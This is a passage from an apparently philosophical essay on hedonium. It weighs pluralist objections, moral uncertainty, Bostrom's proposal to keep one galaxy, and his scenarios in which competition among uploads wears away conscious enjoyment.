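
But he doesn't think these things have value without anyone to experience them. A screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a locked room, where no one sees them, would be worthless to him. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. Hedonium would have the enjoyment without the discovery.

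Yudkowsky's post is mostly about what he values, so a hedonist can accept nearly all of it. A commenter, Toby, replied that a person might refuse the pill because of his psychology, even though taking it would make his life go better. The same objection applies to the argument from Nozick's machine, because a person's refusal to plug in doesn't show that his life would go worse if he did.

#### Why several goods may not be enough

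Believing in several goods doesn't by itself defeat the argument for hedonium. Pummer (2017) notes that most pluralists count pleasure among those goods. If they simply add the goods together, a large enough amount of pleasure will outweigh the rest.

In the comparison above, suppose the friendship, knowledge and freedom in a year of varied life are together worth F units of pleasure. Varied lives are the better use of the energy only if

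10,000 × (10 + F) > 2,000,000

which means that F must be more than 190. The other goods in a year would have to be worth nineteen times as much as its pleasure. Some pluralists might accept that. But if engineers made bare pleasure a thousand times cheaper, F would have to be almost 200,000, and few people believe that a year's friendships are worth 20,000 times as much as its joys.

Yudkowsky's remark about the screensaver suggests a better defence. If enjoyment has its full value only when its object is real, then bare pleasure may be worth much less than the table implies, or nothing. A pluralist could also reject the premise that each further amount of pleasure adds the same value, and hold that each adds less than the one before. Either defence stops the total from growing without limit as bare pleasure becomes easier to produce, provided the value of bare pleasure is zero or levels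 off.

### A machine with nothing but pleasure

Surveys about Nozick's machine can't show what people think of hedonium, because his machine offers a whole imaginary life. Kelly Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that later versions of the machine have the same fault. Users could still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy inside it, so someone who agrees to enter may want those things as well as pleasure. The majority who chose the machine in some surveys may therefore not be hedonists.

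Inglis designed the Universal Pure Pleasure Machine to remove everything except pleasure, and found that people widely rejected it. Inglis concludes that, as Nozick assumed, most people are not satisfied with hedonism, and that hedonism is a deficient theory of value.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier surveys that people want more than pleasure. But the paper's subtitle, "Suicide or nirvana?", suggests a reason for refusing that a hedonist could share. A woman who would lose her memories, thoughts and surroundings might doubt that the creature enjoying itself afterwards would be her. If so, she could refuse because she doesn't want to die, and still think that creating a new being with the same pleasure would be good. To test opinions about hedonium, researchers would need to ask whether creating pleasure where nobody lives now would improve the universe.

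### How hedonists answer

A hedonist can say that our reactions to hedonium are unreliable because we can't imagine such large amounts. Most people who dislike the second row of the table would dislike it just as much if the total were 2 billion instead of 2 million, so their reaction can't depend on the amount of pleasure. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have judged the amount too small. But it doesn't apply to someone who thinks bare pleasure is worthless, because on that view more of it adds no value.

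Familiarity may also bias us. Every pleasure we know of has occurred in a life, and we have lived among people and other animals, so we find it easier to care about them than about a block of computing material. *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* (Rawlette, 2010) builds on the point that people often get more pleasure by valuing other things for their own sake. In that case, we would have good reason to train ourselves and our children to value friendship in itself even if hedonism were true, and we would then feel that a universe without friendship lacked something.

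Rawlette's argument explains the intuition well but shows only that the intuition is compatible with hedonism. People would also value friendship for its own sake if it were good in itself. To choose between these explanations, we need some other reason to believe that pleasure alone is good.

The remaining reply is to accept the conclusion. If pleasure is what makes happy lives good, and hedonium contains far more of it, then our disappointment at losing those lives is like a child's disappointment at swapping one large coin for several small ones worth more in total. This reply is consistent but has severe consequences. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some digital minds could become what Nozick called utility monsters, beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, and hedonium would be the extreme case. A hedonist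 who accepted the argument would have to hand over her house, her food and her children's future whenever the materials could produce more pleasure.

### Moral uncertainty

A designer who is almost sure that hedonism is true still has reason to include friendship in her plans, in case it is valuable in itself. Similarly, a designer who doubts hedonism has reason to make some hedonium, in case hedonism is true. Both might multiply the value that each view assigns to an outcome by the probability that the view is correct.

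Suppose she gives hedonism a 10% chance. She gives a 90% chance to a view on which bare pleasure is worthless and a year of varied life is worth 200 units. Using all the energy for varied lives then has an expected value of

0.9 × (10,000 × 200) + 0.1 × 100,000 = 1,810,000

Using it all for bare pleasure has an expected value of 0.1 × 2,000,000 = 200,000, so she chooses the lives. But if the same resources could produce a thousand times as much bare pleasure, its expected value would rise to 200 million, and she would have to choose it even though she is 90% sure it is worthless. Under her method, a theory she thinks unlikely can determine her choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. The method also assumes that both theories measure value in the same units, but neither theory includes a way to do this.

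She could avoid both problems by giving each view a share of the energy in proportion to its probability. Varied lives would get 900,000 units and bare pleasure 100,000. This rule requires no common unit, and bare pleasure wouldn't get a larger share if it took less energy to produce. But the rule's only obvious justification is fairness between theories, and theories can't be treated unfairly the way people can.

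### Keeping one galaxy

Bostrom prefers a division far more generous to hedonism. He suggests turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keeping one galaxy, the Milky Way, for ourselves. A hundred billion galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible. In ours, people and other animals could build civilisations that lasted for billions of years. The 1% row of the table shows the appeal of such a plan, with 100 years of varied life for a loss of less than 1% of the pleasure.

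Bostrom admits that if hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, anyone who prefers this plan doesn't always put acting rightly first. But he thinks the preference is consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström disagrees. Both plans have the same effects in the other galaxies, so he thinks we should judge the choice by its effects in the Milky Way. The preserve there might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings, while hedonium could support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the hedonist's standards, choosing the preserve would be worse than every crime in history. Excusing it because the loss is a small fraction of the total would be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

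Häggström says he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objects only to calling it consistent with taking morality seriously. His objection succeeds against someone who accepts hedonistic utilitarianism, but a pluralist who thinks each further galaxy of pleasure adds less value than the last can defend the preserve on moral grounds, because the first galaxy of varied lives may then be worth more than the hundred-billionth galaxy of bare pleasure.

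Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers how people might live in such a place. He imagines a "solved world", in which machines do all the necessary work and people can redesign their own minds. Nobody needs to earn a living, or even exercise to stay fit. Bostrom builds a good life there in layers. The first is pleasure, which he thinks critics dismiss too quickly. He then adds experiences worth having in themselves, such as appreciating beauty, and activities that people pursue for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game, and find purposes in their traditions and their ties to one another.

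The people in this picture could be far happier than anyone alive today, so choosing it over hedonium needn't limit them to ordinary moods. But each layer uses energy that could have produced more bare pleasure, so a hedonist would think the later layers wasteful unless they were the most energy-efficient way to make people happy.

### Competition among future minds

All these plans assume that someone can decide what the future will contain. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) worries that nobody will be able to, and that competition will gradually remove whatever isn't useful for winning. He thinks we have no good reason to rule this out, though he doesn't predict it.

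Bostrom worries about a scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, in which uploads (human minds copied into computers) begin to buy skills that they used to exercise themselves. An upload pays a specialised program to do its accounts, then another to put its thoughts into words, and finally another to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves lose business to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom admits that efficient minds might still need a roughly human mixture of abilities, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

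In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers may still be conscious, but those who spend time on jokes, music or love lose out to those who do only dull, repetitive work. Competition is weaker today partly because people reproduce slowly and many want few children. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double within days. Unless some authority limited copying, the population would grow faster than the economy, and average income would fall to the minimum needed to survive.

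Even a small handicap could matter at that speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uploads that only work double every day, while an equally large group that takes time for enjoyment doubles every 1.1 days. After 110 days, the workers have doubled 110 times and the others 100 times, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, workers for each of the others. Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted, and this example fits the milder one, since the playful uploads have grown in number but become a tiny share of the population. If resources then run out and the workers take what the others have, the playful uploads could disappear.

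#### Whether cheerfulness could survive

Pleasure might survive if it helped minds compete. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) repeats a suggestion that cheerfulness evolved partly as a signal. Cheerful people appear healthy, secure and well liked, which may have made them more popular. Music and jokes may also have displayed abilities that are hard to fake. If future minds needed to impress one another, they might keep some of these habits.

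Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many animal displays exist to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without mating. Future minds might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank today checks a customer's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch. And some displays have little value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, for instance, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

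In Rayo and Becker's model, adding a constant to a forager's happiness doesn't change how hard she works, so selection would not favor removing the constant if producing it took no resources. Uploads that loved dull work might therefore compete as well as uploads that hated it. A hedonist would think the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario much better if the drudgery felt wonderful, though someone who values art and friendship would still think it a terrible loss. But if producing happiness takes even a little extra computation, competition would tend to remove it, and a world of unconscious programs would contain nothing that either of them values.

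The same pressures would discourage hedonium. Hedonic Treader, a pseudonymous reader of Shulman's essay, pointed out that beings that spent their resources on reproduction would outcompete those that spent them on bare pleasure. He also expected hedonium and dolorium to appear together, because a powerful group that cared about pleasure would give its rivals a reason to extort resources from it by threatening to create suffering.

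Distance may limit how far selection can go. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman considers colonisers whose probes travel slightly more slowly than their rivals'. The expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach, so a slower probe can fall only so far behind. At close to the speed of light, a probe slower by one part in a trillion would arrive about four days late after travelling 10 billion light-years. If caring about happiness slowed colonisers only that much, they could claim nearly as many galaxies as those who didn't care about it. This doesn't protect the uploads in Bostrom's scenarios, which compete at home and could go through thousands of generations before a probe reached the nearest star.

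Bostrom argues that if future conditions favour joyless minds, the only remedy may be a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power. It could change which minds succeed, for example by taxing those that copied themselves without limit and subsidising those that made time for music. A singleton with that much power could also turn every galaxy into hedonium, and there would be no rival to stop it. People who want a future of varied lives would have to settle what the singleton valued before giving it control.
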